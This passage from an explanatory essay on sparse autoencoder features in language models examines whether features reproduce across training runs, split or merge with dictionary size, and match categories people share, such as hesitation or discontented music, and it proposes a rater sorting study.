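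Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, reached the opposite conclusion about TopK. On artificial data with 16 known directions in 8 dimensions, TopK matched the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a standard autoencoder. They also proved that two TopK runs must learn the same dictionary under certain conditions, one of which is perfect reconstruction. The TopK autoencoders in the table above miss more than a tenth of the variance, so the proof doesn't cover them. On a real language model, Song and colleagues reported a consistency of 0.80 for TopK, which is the average cosine similarity over all pairs, not the share of features that recurred.

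An unstable feature can still be meaningful. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different runs occupy much the same region of the space, though their individual directions differ. In an artificial test, they placed 20 of 100 true directions in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Hesitation could plausibly be a similar case. The inner-conflict region in Claude 3 Sonnet had no clear borders, so one run might have a feature for reluctance and another might divide the same region between timid people and difficult choices. Both sets of features would be accurate, but neither would include a uniquely correct feature for hesitation.

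Public autoencoders can also be less independent than they look. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in the first Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. Finding a hesitation feature in two of them would therefore be only weak confirmation.

### Chance matches and the amount of training data

A similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated dictionaries would score. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, compares each score with that of random dictionaries. With limited computing power, reconstruction seemed to have stopped improving while the similarity between runs was still within 1.5% of the random baseline. Longer training made the directions more similar, but agreement on when features fired lagged behind.

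Gerasimov and colleagues used a different baseline, a GPT-2 with random weights. Autoencoders trained on it had very few stable features, so checking whether features reappear across seeds reveals a problem that description scores don't show.

The amount of training data also affects whether a feature reappears. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with versions trained on 500 million. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 2B. "Same partner" means the encoder weights and the directions lead to the same match, however weak. "Strict match" also requires both similarities to exceed 0.7.

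| Training tokens | TopK variant, same partner | TopK variant, strict match | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

The looser criterion accepts poor matches. In one weakly aligned pair, the small run's feature responded to the word "average" and nearby statistics, while its partner responded to mathematical formatting and code. Even the strict figures may make the method look better than it is, because two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same feature number in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely unless both runs had started from the same random weights.

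Reconstruction was often close to its final quality after 25 million tokens, and description scores did not rise consistently with more data, so neither measure can show that an autoencoder has trained long enough to have reproducible features. Even when Gerasimov and colleagues continued training to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%.

### How features split as the dictionary grows

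A feature may also fail to reappear because the second dictionary has a different size. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their dictionary of 1 million features, two in the one with 4 million and eleven in the one with 34 million. The features in the larger dictionaries have similar directions to the original but more specific meanings, which is typical of feature splitting. Larger dictionaries also add concepts that smaller ones lack. The two larger dictionaries contained a group of earthquake features, close to the San Francisco features on a map of the features, that had no counterpart in the smallest.

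The same process could produce "genres of music that express discontent" and then remove it again, as in this invented example:

| Dictionary | Features for a passage about angry music |
|---|---|
| Small | music |
| Medium | genres that express discontent |
| Large | punk; grunge; protest folk; political hip-hop |

Amodei's phrase would accurately describe the feature in the medium dictionary. In the large one, the phrase would fit no single feature, although the four together might fire on the same passages. Someone who steered with the punk feature would get punk and might wrongly conclude that the model had no broader category. The broad category might also never appear, because music could split by sound or decade instead. To find out, a tester would compare the combined firing of the narrow features with the firing of the broad one on the same texts.

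### Canonical units and atomic features

Features can change with dictionary size, and Leask and colleagues argue that no size gives the right ones. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and made of units that can't be divided further, and they tested the last two properties.

Researchers tested completeness by adding features from a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 features, one at a time, to a dictionary of 768. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the feature mostly duplicated something already there. The larger dictionary had 657 features without a close match in the smaller one, including one for the phrase "make sure". At each step up to 12,288 features, the larger dictionary again had features without a close match in the smaller one.

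To test whether features can be divided, they treated the directions of 49,152 features as data and trained a second, much smaller autoencoder on them. It broke the feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so features are not simply sums of these parts. But the result fits a known incentive for larger dictionaries to merge concepts into combined features. A small dictionary might represent three colours and three shapes with six features, and activate two of them for a blue square. A larger one can use nine features, one for each combination, and activate only one at a time, which lowers the penalty for activity without adding information.

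"Genres of music that express discontent" seems to combine music with discontent much as "blue square" combines a shape with a colour. Whether the combination gets its own feature could depend more on the dictionary than on any category in the model. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task, and note that they studied only two language models and no dictionaries as large as Anthropic's.

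Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They assume that a model builds each vector from a few members of a fixed set of atomic features. They prove that larger dictionaries should then recover more of these atomic features, starting with the most common, provided that the number of active features is about right. They tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, with dictionaries from 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionary had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features.

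The theory also predicts that broad features lost through splitting will return in larger dictionaries. In the smallest dictionary, a feature for the initial letter A fired on almost all the examples beginning with that letter. In a dictionary of 2,048 features, it fired on only 24% of the examples beginning with "ab", but in one of 131,072 it fired on 95%. The loss disappeared when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries activate more features at once, so the limit on active features may cause much of the splitting. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg suspect that Anthropic set its penalty on feature activity too high, and that the features clustered around the Golden Gate Bridge are therefore mixtures of atoms.

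This gives a testable prediction for the music example. If discontented music is an atom, a sufficiently large dictionary should have a feature for it alongside those for punk and grunge, whereas a mixture should eventually separate into music and discontent. The only musical hierarchy the paper illustrates runs from music to jazz to John Coltrane, which covers genres and names but not attitudes. The theory also remains untested on the residual streams that most published features come from. The atoms may differ between models, since only about 11,000 of the 131,072 features in one embedding model closely matched the firing of a feature in the other.

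Other researchers try to make the autoencoder more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, kept those that recurred most often, and briefly trained a new autoencoder starting from them. The new autoencoder had fewer unstable features and rebuilt the vectors about as well as an ordinary one. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) instead regularizes the weights during training.

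### How small dictionaries merge concepts

Small dictionaries are no safer than large ones, because they merge concepts that tend to occur together. Chanin and colleagues call this "feature hedging", a term that here has nothing to do with cautious language.

Suppose that a dictionary has room for only one feature. Of 100 passages, 30 show hesitation alone, with the vector (1, 0), 10 show hesitation with an apology, with the vector (1, 1), and the other 60 have the vector (0, 0). A feature with the direction (1, 0) reconstructs the 30 perfectly but leaves a squared error of 1 on each of the 10, for a total of 10. Tilting the direction to (0.96, 0.28) adds an error of 0.08 to each of the 30 but reduces the error on each of the 10 to 0.46. This lowers the total to about 7, so training would tilt the feature. The tilted feature would also fire weakly on an apology without hesitation.

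Concepts that tend to exclude each other also get mixed, but with a negative sign. If people in the training text seldom hesitate when they are angry, the feature for hesitation may include a little "not angry". In the simplest case, with a single feature, concepts that occurred independently did not get mixed this way.

Merging gets worse as dictionaries shrink, while absorption gets worse as they grow. Chanin and colleagues measured merging in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B by adding 64 features to a trained autoencoder, continuing the training and checking how far the old directions moved along the new ones. Merging was much stronger in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer, but it persisted at 65,536, the largest size they tested. They also adjusted the Matryoshka design, which trains small dictionaries inside larger ones, so that merging and absorption partly cancel out. This improved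 most test results but did not eliminate either error.

Trained autoencoders don't always reach the state that the loss favors. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, ran 200 trials on artificial data in which some concepts occurred only together with others. None of the trials recovered all the true directions or merged them. The features rebuilt the data almost perfectly but typically had a similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 to the nearest true direction. So a blurred hesitation feature isn't necessarily a blend of hesitation and one neighboring concept.

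### How rare a concept can be

Some concepts may have no feature because they are too rare. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. To search for a feature, they gave the model a prompt naming the concept and took the five features that fired most strongly at the end of the prompt. A person then judged whether any of those features' descriptions specifically identified the concept.

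They then compared 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) with how often their names occurred in text like the training data. Common concepts almost always had a feature and rare ones seldom did. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having one was slightly below

$$f_{50} \approx \frac{1}{N_{\text{live}}}$$

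where $N_{\text{live}}$ is the number of live features, those that fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Dictionary size | Live features | Frequency for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 1 million | once in 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | about 2.7 million | once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | about 12 million | once in 12 million tokens |

A concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens, or roughly once in 750 novels, is about eight times too rare to have an even chance of a feature in the largest dictionary. For an even chance, a dictionary would need about 100 million live features, or more than 280 million features in total if the share of live features stayed the same. The total would probably be higher, because that share fell as the dictionaries grew.

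If an autoencoder has no feature for a concept, the model may still represent that concept, and the autoencoder may still capture it through a combination of other features. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Similarly, features for music and discontent could together identify angry genres.

The rule is hard to apply to Amodei's examples. The researchers chose concepts that a single unambiguous word can express, and counted them by searching for that word. Even then, the element lead was hard to count because "lead" is also a verb. A search for "hesitate" would miss the diver who walks back and would count every "don't hesitate to call". Hesitation is surely common enough to exceed the threshold anyway, so splitting and merging are bigger risks for it than rarity.

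Discontented music could be on either side of the line. A language model could label a random sample of text for it, but if it occurred once in 12 million tokens, finding ten examples would take about 120 million tokens. It is also unclear what counts as one occurrence. A city's name takes up a token or two, but a review of an angry record can fill a page, and the measured frequency depends heavily on whether that page counts as one occurrence or a thousand.

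## Deciding whether the feature matches a category people share

Saying that a feature "is" hesitation could mean any of three things. One is that the feature is a repeatable pattern, which fires on much the same texts each time and reappears in a new training run. Another is that people can describe the pattern in a phrase that lets a reader predict where the feature fires. The strongest claim is that people already have this category and would group the same passages together without having seen the phrase.

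A pattern can be easy to describe without being a category anyone uses. Suppose a feature fires on sentences that mention both water and a number. Any reader could apply that description almost without error, but nobody thinks of such sentences as belonging together.

The tests so far mainly examine the pattern and its description. Retraining shows whether the pattern repeats, while scores, counterexamples and steering show how well the description fits it. The person or model judging the fit nearly always starts from the description.

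Recent studies with human raters have the same limit. In *C²R* (2026), three people replaced the scoring model for 30 features of Gemma 2 2B, and each made 450 predictions about where the features would fire. Their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time, and the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.74. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two people rated the plausibility of proposed interpretations of 40 features, without seeing each other's ratings or the system's scores. They agreed on whether the interpretation was good enough for 92.5% of the features, which gives a kappa of 0.826 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). People can evidently judge descriptions consistently, but they would probably be just as consistent when judging descriptions of features for simple concepts such as water and numbers.

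A familiar category can also fit many different features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examines 722 features of two language models for which experts had written short labels. The experts used only 235 different labels, and "plural nouns" alone covered 101 features in 18 layers. English speakers share the category of plural nouns, but the label doesn't distinguish those 101 features from one another. The label "hesitation" could likewise fit many features without distinguishing them.

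### Typical cases, family resemblance and categories made for a purpose

People consider a chair a better example of furniture than a radio, and some chairs better examples of chairs than others. *Family Resemblances* (Rosch and Mervis, 1975) starts from the observation that people grade the members of a category in this way. Philosophers and psychologists had long assumed that a category has a definition and that everything that meets it is an equally good member.

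Rosch and Mervis took an explanation from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had argued that the things a word refers to need not have anything in common. They may instead be related like the letter pairs AB, BC, CD and DE, where each pair shares a letter with a neighbour but no letter occurs in all four. To test this, Rosch and Mervis chose 20 members from each of six categories, including furniture, fruit and weapons. They asked 400 students to list the attributes of things such as a lamp or a plum, with a minute and a half for each. In four of the categories, only one attribute applied to all 20 members, and in the other two none did. Some of these common attributes, such as "you eat it" for fruit, didn't help to pick out the category either. The members that shared the most attributes with the rest were those that other people had rated as most typical.

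Categories like these have unclear boundaries. In an experiment in *Natural categories* (1978), thirty students judged twice, in separate sessions, whether each of 540 things belonged to a given category. They agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, but on bookends and similar cases they disagreed with one another and often with their own earlier answers. A feature therefore can't match people's answers perfectly. Some weak activations on near misses may reflect the same unclear boundaries, though they may also be noise.

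Other categories exist only because somebody needs them. Barsalou (1983), in *Ad hoc categories*, gives the example of things to take from one's home during a fire, which include children, the dog, the stereo and a blanket. Feathers, wings and nests tend to occur together, which makes birds a fairly easy category to notice. Children and stereos have no similar set of shared properties, and belong together only because of the goal of saving what matters.

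Barsalou compared nine ad hoc categories with nine common ones. He asked 20 students for the first four examples of each that came to mind, which gave 80 answers per category. On average, those answers included 20 different items for the common categories and 37 for the ad hoc ones, so the students' examples overlapped much less for the ad hoc categories. When he gave twelve other students the examples and asked how typical each was, they agreed about as much on the ad hoc categories as on the common ones. The average correlation between two students' ratings was 0.56 for the ad hoc categories and 0.50 for the common ones.

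This matters for features because most tests with raters resemble the second task. If people agree equally well about a category they have just learned, their agreement can't show that they already had it. A better test is whether the members bring the category to mind, and Barsalou found this link much weaker for ad hoc categories. One of his categories was ways to escape being killed by the Mafia, which few readers would guess from the members "sail around the world", "go to Mexico" and "become a drunk in Detroit".

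### Which kind of category discontented music is

Suppose listeners listed attributes for four genres that Amodei's phrase might cover. The results below are invented. Drill is a bleak style of rap that began in Chicago.

| Attribute | Punk | Blues | Protest folk | Drill | Genres that have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guitar | yes | yes | yes | – | 3 |
| Songs about hardship | – | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
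| Blames somebody | yes | – | yes | – | 2 |
| Rough or shouted voice | yes | yes | – | – | 2 |
| Electronic beat | – | – | – | yes | 1 |
| Family resemblance | 7 | 8 | 8 | 4 | |

Rosch and Mervis gave each attribute one point for every member that has it, then scored each member by adding up the points for its attributes. Punk, for instance, scores 3 + 2 + 2 = 7. The four genres look like a family because their attributes overlap, though no attribute in the table belongs to all four. Drill scores lowest, so it is the least typical member. But country music, with its guitars and songs about hardship, would score 6, more than drill. Overlapping attributes therefore don't identify the genres that express discontent.

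A single condition picks them out, which makes the phrase look more like one of Barsalou's categories, "things that can float". Boats and basketballs can both float but have little else in common. People still find some members of such categories more typical than others, even though the condition is clear. A feature that fires strongly on punk and weakly on drill would fit this pattern, but so would a feature for almost any other category with punk near its centre.

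The category may be familiar to some people, though. Barsalou suggests that an ad hoc category can become well established if people use it often enough. Music critics and people who choose songs for demonstrations may well think of these genres together, and language models are trained on a great deal of criticism. The familiar category "protest music" is narrower, since it leaves out most of the blues.

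The individual cases differ in how much disagreement they would probably cause:

- **Punk** is the easy case, in both its sound and its reputation.
- **Protest folk** belongs because of its message, although much of it sounds gentle.
- **Blues** is doubtful. Many of its songs complain about poverty or a faithless lover, but a listener may hear sorrow or consolation in them instead.
- **Drill** is doubtful for another reason. One listener hears an account of deprivation, and another hears a threat to a rival gang.
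- **A cheerful punk song** would get different answers depending on whether somebody asked the raters about the genre or the song.

Published music features mostly match plainer categories. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which concerns a model that turns sentences into vectors, lists one feature for the punk band the Ramones and another for summaries of music critics' opinions. People can recognise both categories without the idea of discontent.

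### A person at a door, an engine and a lukewarm endorsement

A woman who stops with her hand on the doorknob is a typical case of hesitation. Mechanics say an engine hesitates when the power comes a moment after the driver presses the accelerator. A referee who writes "I expect she would do the job adequately" is holding back full approval without pausing.

These cases have what Wittgenstein called a family resemblance. The woman shows both delay and reluctance, the engine only delay, and the endorsement only reluctance. So the woman resembles each of the others, while the engine and the endorsement have nothing obvious in common. A single feature for all three would match a family of cases, with human hesitation as the central one. Two features, one for delay and one for reluctance, would describe the same texts just as well, and both would fire on the text about the woman.

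Psychologists who study metaphor have two main accounts of how people understand a statement that a market hesitated. One is that readers compare the market to a person and apply what they know about people to it. The other is that the verb stands for a broader category, such as things that stop briefly before going on, which includes both the person and the market. A feature that covers literal and figurative hesitation would fit the second account better. Readers may do neither with familiar expressions. A mechanic who reads that an engine hesitates probably doesn't think of a nervous person, because the word has a second meaning in the trade.

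Evidence from features is thin. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, looked up the features of the one-layer model from 2023 that fire on the word "growing" in the third sentence of *Moby-Dick*, where the narrator finds himself "growing grim". The most important was a feature for "grow" and its inflections. According to its machine-written description, it responds especially to literal growth, in size or quantity, but it fired on Melville's figurative use at 45% of its maximum. The feature may just be responding to the verb, which is the same in both uses. Grindrod says he picked the example for its clarity.

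A feature can group largely unrelated things because they share a word. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) found a feature in a vision model that covers swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. They attribute this to the model's training on captioned images, since captions can call all of these "pool". A feature that combined financial hedges with cautious statements could have a similar origin, since both are called "hedges". But a shared word doesn't always lead to a shared feature, as the separate features for medical and legal immunity show.

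### What a feature could stand for

Even a feature that fires on every hesitant passage might not stand for the concept of hesitation. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that features are of several kinds. Some may correspond to concepts, such as Rwanda, and others to propositions, such as that a piece of code is unsafe, or to attitudes, such as the model's own uncertainty. Still others may reflect a trait of the system, such as sycophancy, or carry information that is useful to the network but means nothing to people. A model can flatter its user without the concept of flattery being active, just as a person can be a flatterer without thinking about flattery.

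A feature that seems to represent hesitation might represent the hesitation of somebody in the text, the model's uncertainty about what comes next, or a tentative way of writing. One could separate the first two with a story about a hesitant diver whose next move is obvious and a flatly worded question about an obscure fact that the model can't predict. A feature for a character's hesitation should fire on the story, while one for the model's uncertainty should fire on the question, although nobody in it hesitates.

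Chalmers also has doubts about the evidence for the concepts themselves. The Golden Gate Bridge feature can respond to other bridges, and he finds it somewhat questionable that Claude's own judgements determine how people interpret Claude's features.

Ronge and colleagues tested whether their coffee and coffin features fired on instances of a concept and affected its role in the output. These two conditions come from the philosopher Timo Freiesleben, who developed them mainly for single neurons in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023). He found that the neurons people had offered as examples often failed both. In one well-known study of vision models, a neuron's active region overlapped with the labelled object by at most 30%, and the researchers counted a 4% overlap as a match.

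These conditions test the model strictly but require little evidence that people share the concept. For Freiesleben, a concept counts as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it effectively, so "genres of music that express discontent" counts if a single reader understands the phrase. A feature that met both of his conditions would show that the model represents a concept people can grasp, but not that many people use it. Peng and colleagues apply a similar standard when they identify concepts with descriptions in ordinary language, and that standard is enough for suggesting hypotheses about headlines.

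Grindrod argues that a feature can be interpretable without being a unit of meaning. He imagines printing every English word on a separate sheet of paper and cutting each sheet into ten strips. Many strips would be identical, so thousands of words could be rebuilt from a common stock, but studying the strips would reveal nothing about what the words mean. Similarly, features can be combined to rebuild activation vectors without being the parts that make up meanings. He grants that interpretable features are some evidence for such parts, but the ones he sampled, which include features for air conditioning and video compression, look too specific to be them. Hesitation could still be a category that people share, even if it is no more basic a unit of meaning than air conditioning.

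Another approach is to define a feature's meaning by its effect on the model's behaviour. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) does this on the grounds that language models have no senses and don't use language as people do. A feature then means "plural" to the extent that it affects whether the model produces a plural verb. This works well for grammar, where anyone can check the verb. But to find out whether a feature makes a model's output hesitant, somebody has to recognise hesitation in the output, which again raises the question of whether people share that category.

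### Whether an English phrase imposes a category

Every description of a feature uses words that people invented for their own purposes. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that humans and machines have different concepts, and conclude that existing words won't be enough. They propose inventing new words, and show that one for answer length can be used to control how long a model's answers are. Freiesleben warns of confirmation bias, because people who look for familiar concepts tend to find them. He speculates that humans don't use most of the concepts that are useful for prediction.

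Amodei's phrase "literally or figuratively hedging or hesitating" gives this objection some support. It contains two "or"s, and writers often use "or" when no single word fits. The feature might track one regularity that English divides between several words, or it might track several unrelated regularities.

The best reply is the report by Templeton and colleagues that many features of Claude 3 Sonnet respond to the same concept in different languages and in images, although the autoencoders were trained only on text. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, responds to photographs of the bridge. Some features also respond to both concrete and abstract cases, such as code with a security flaw and a discussion of security flaws. The English descriptions can't have created these groupings, because the features existed before anybody described them.

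A feature that responds to the same bridge in several languages and in photographs is unlikely to be only a pattern in English spelling. But these responses are a weaker answer to Hewitt and colleagues, because a machine concept with no English name could also appear in French text and in photographs, and the nearest English phrase would still misdescribe it. The bridge is also an easy case, since speakers of all languages can point to the same object. Ronge and colleagues mention the natural abstraction hypothesis, according to which different cognitive systems converge on similar concepts, but convergence on bridges would be little evidence of convergence on attitudes.

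The same approach would be more informative with a concept that languages divide differently. A tester could translate examples of cautious and financial hedging into a language that has unrelated words for the two. If the feature fires on both in English but only on the cautious statements in translation, it grouped them because English uses the same word for both. Pictures would help with literal hesitation because they can show it without cue words. A tester could compare how the feature responds to a photograph of a diver looking down from the board and to one of the same diver in mid-air.

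### Comparisons with human labels and hierarchies

The most careful comparisons of features with human-labelled categories come from vision models. Klotz and colleagues tried dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features on labelled pictures of birds and everyday scenes, and compared the best single feature for each label with a group of up to three. The groups consistently matched the labels better. For example, "striped belly" might be split between a feature for stripes and one for bellies. Even the groups matched the labels much less well than a linear probe trained on them.

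Their results also show why a match with labels needs a second test. With TopK autoencoders, the match to the bird labels improved as the dictionary grew, up to 2,048 features. But when the researchers changed one attribute in a picture, the matched features responded much less reliably in large dictionaries than in small ones. A large dictionary has more features that happen to occur together with a label. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size, which also rises with the number of features.

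People also arrange categories in levels, such as robin, bird and animal. Grandien and colleagues looked for such levels in vision models. They used 500,000 images to find which features tend to fire whenever certain others do, and another 500,000 to evaluate the resulting hierarchy. For one model, a standard autoencoder gave a hierarchy of about 2,120 features, of which only about 80 were at the third level or deeper. A newer design did better, with about 1,150 of 3,340 features at those levels. When a general and a specific feature fired together, the general one often responded more weakly when the specific one responded more strongly. This is a milder form of absorption, in which the general feature weakens but still fires.

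Some of the groupings would puzzle people. One hierarchy puts various birds under a general bird feature and divides chickens into roosters, hens and eggs, but it also includes angels, probably because they have wings and feathers. Grandien and colleagues conclude that their measures can't replace human inspection.

For language, *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) compares features with concepts that researchers defined in advance, such as the word "actor" as the subject of a sentence. It measures the probability that a feature is more active on an example with the concept than on one without it. As expected, ordinary autoencoders did worse than ones trained to match the concepts. Grammar determines which sentences contain the concept, just as a photograph largely determines whether a belly is striped. Neither kind of study includes a category that raters might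 disagree about, such as lukewarm endorsement.

### A sorting study

To find out whether people share a category, a researcher has to ask them before telling them what it is. If raters simply sorted a pile of passages, they would probably sort by subject and put all the weddings together. It is better to show three passages on unrelated subjects and ask which two belong together:

1. At the gate he took out his key, looked up at the lit window and put the key away.
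2. The old bus lost speed halfway up the hill, then gathered itself and went on.
3. The ferry left the harbour at noon and reached the island by two.

Raters read three passages and choose the two that belong together. The feature fires on two of the passages but not on the third. All three should be similar in length and style, and none should contain cue words. Raters who see no connection and guess will choose the feature's pair a third of the time. After each choice, raters briefly give a reason, which shows whether they noticed hesitation or something else, such as travel.

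A second group of raters then reads the description and marks each of 100 new passages as fitting it or not. The feature fires on half of these passages. The researcher calculates kappa for each pair of raters, and for each rater paired with the feature:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is $(p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the share of passages on which two raters agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two raters each mark half of 100 passages and agree on 85. They would agree on 50 by chance, so kappa is 0.35 / 0.5 = 0.7. If each rater agrees with the feature on 82 passages, the kappa between rater and feature is 0.64, close to what another human rater would achieve. If the raters reach only 0.3 with one another, we can conclude little from a low kappa for the feature, because there is no settled category for it to match. Some raters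 should repeat the task a week later to measure how often they change their minds.

| Choices without the description | Agreement among raters with the description | Agreement with the feature | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| well above a third | high | high | people share the category |
| about a third | high | high | the description is accurate, but people seldom use the category |
| well above a third | high | low | people see what the texts have in common, but the description is wrong |
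| about a third | low | low | the description names no settled category |

The sets of three can also test how the kinds of hesitation are related. If they form a family in which some members don't resemble each other, raters should often pair a person hesitating at a door with either a hesitating engine or a lukewarm endorsement, but seldom pair the engine with the endorsement. A feature that fires on all three would then be broader than any category people notice unprompted.

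For music, the passages would describe records without naming their genres, and the raters should include both critics and people with no special interest in music. If critics pair the blues with drill and other listeners don't, the category is specific to critics. The raters' reasons matter here too, because someone might pair the two genres for their association with poverty rather than with discontent.

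People are good at finding some link between any two things, so beating the one-third expected by chance is not enough. The researcher should repeat the test with texts from several other features that have equally good description scores and equally varied subjects, including some as arbitrary as a feature for water and numbers. If raters pair those texts just as often, their choices on the hesitation texts reflect the task rather than a category they already had.
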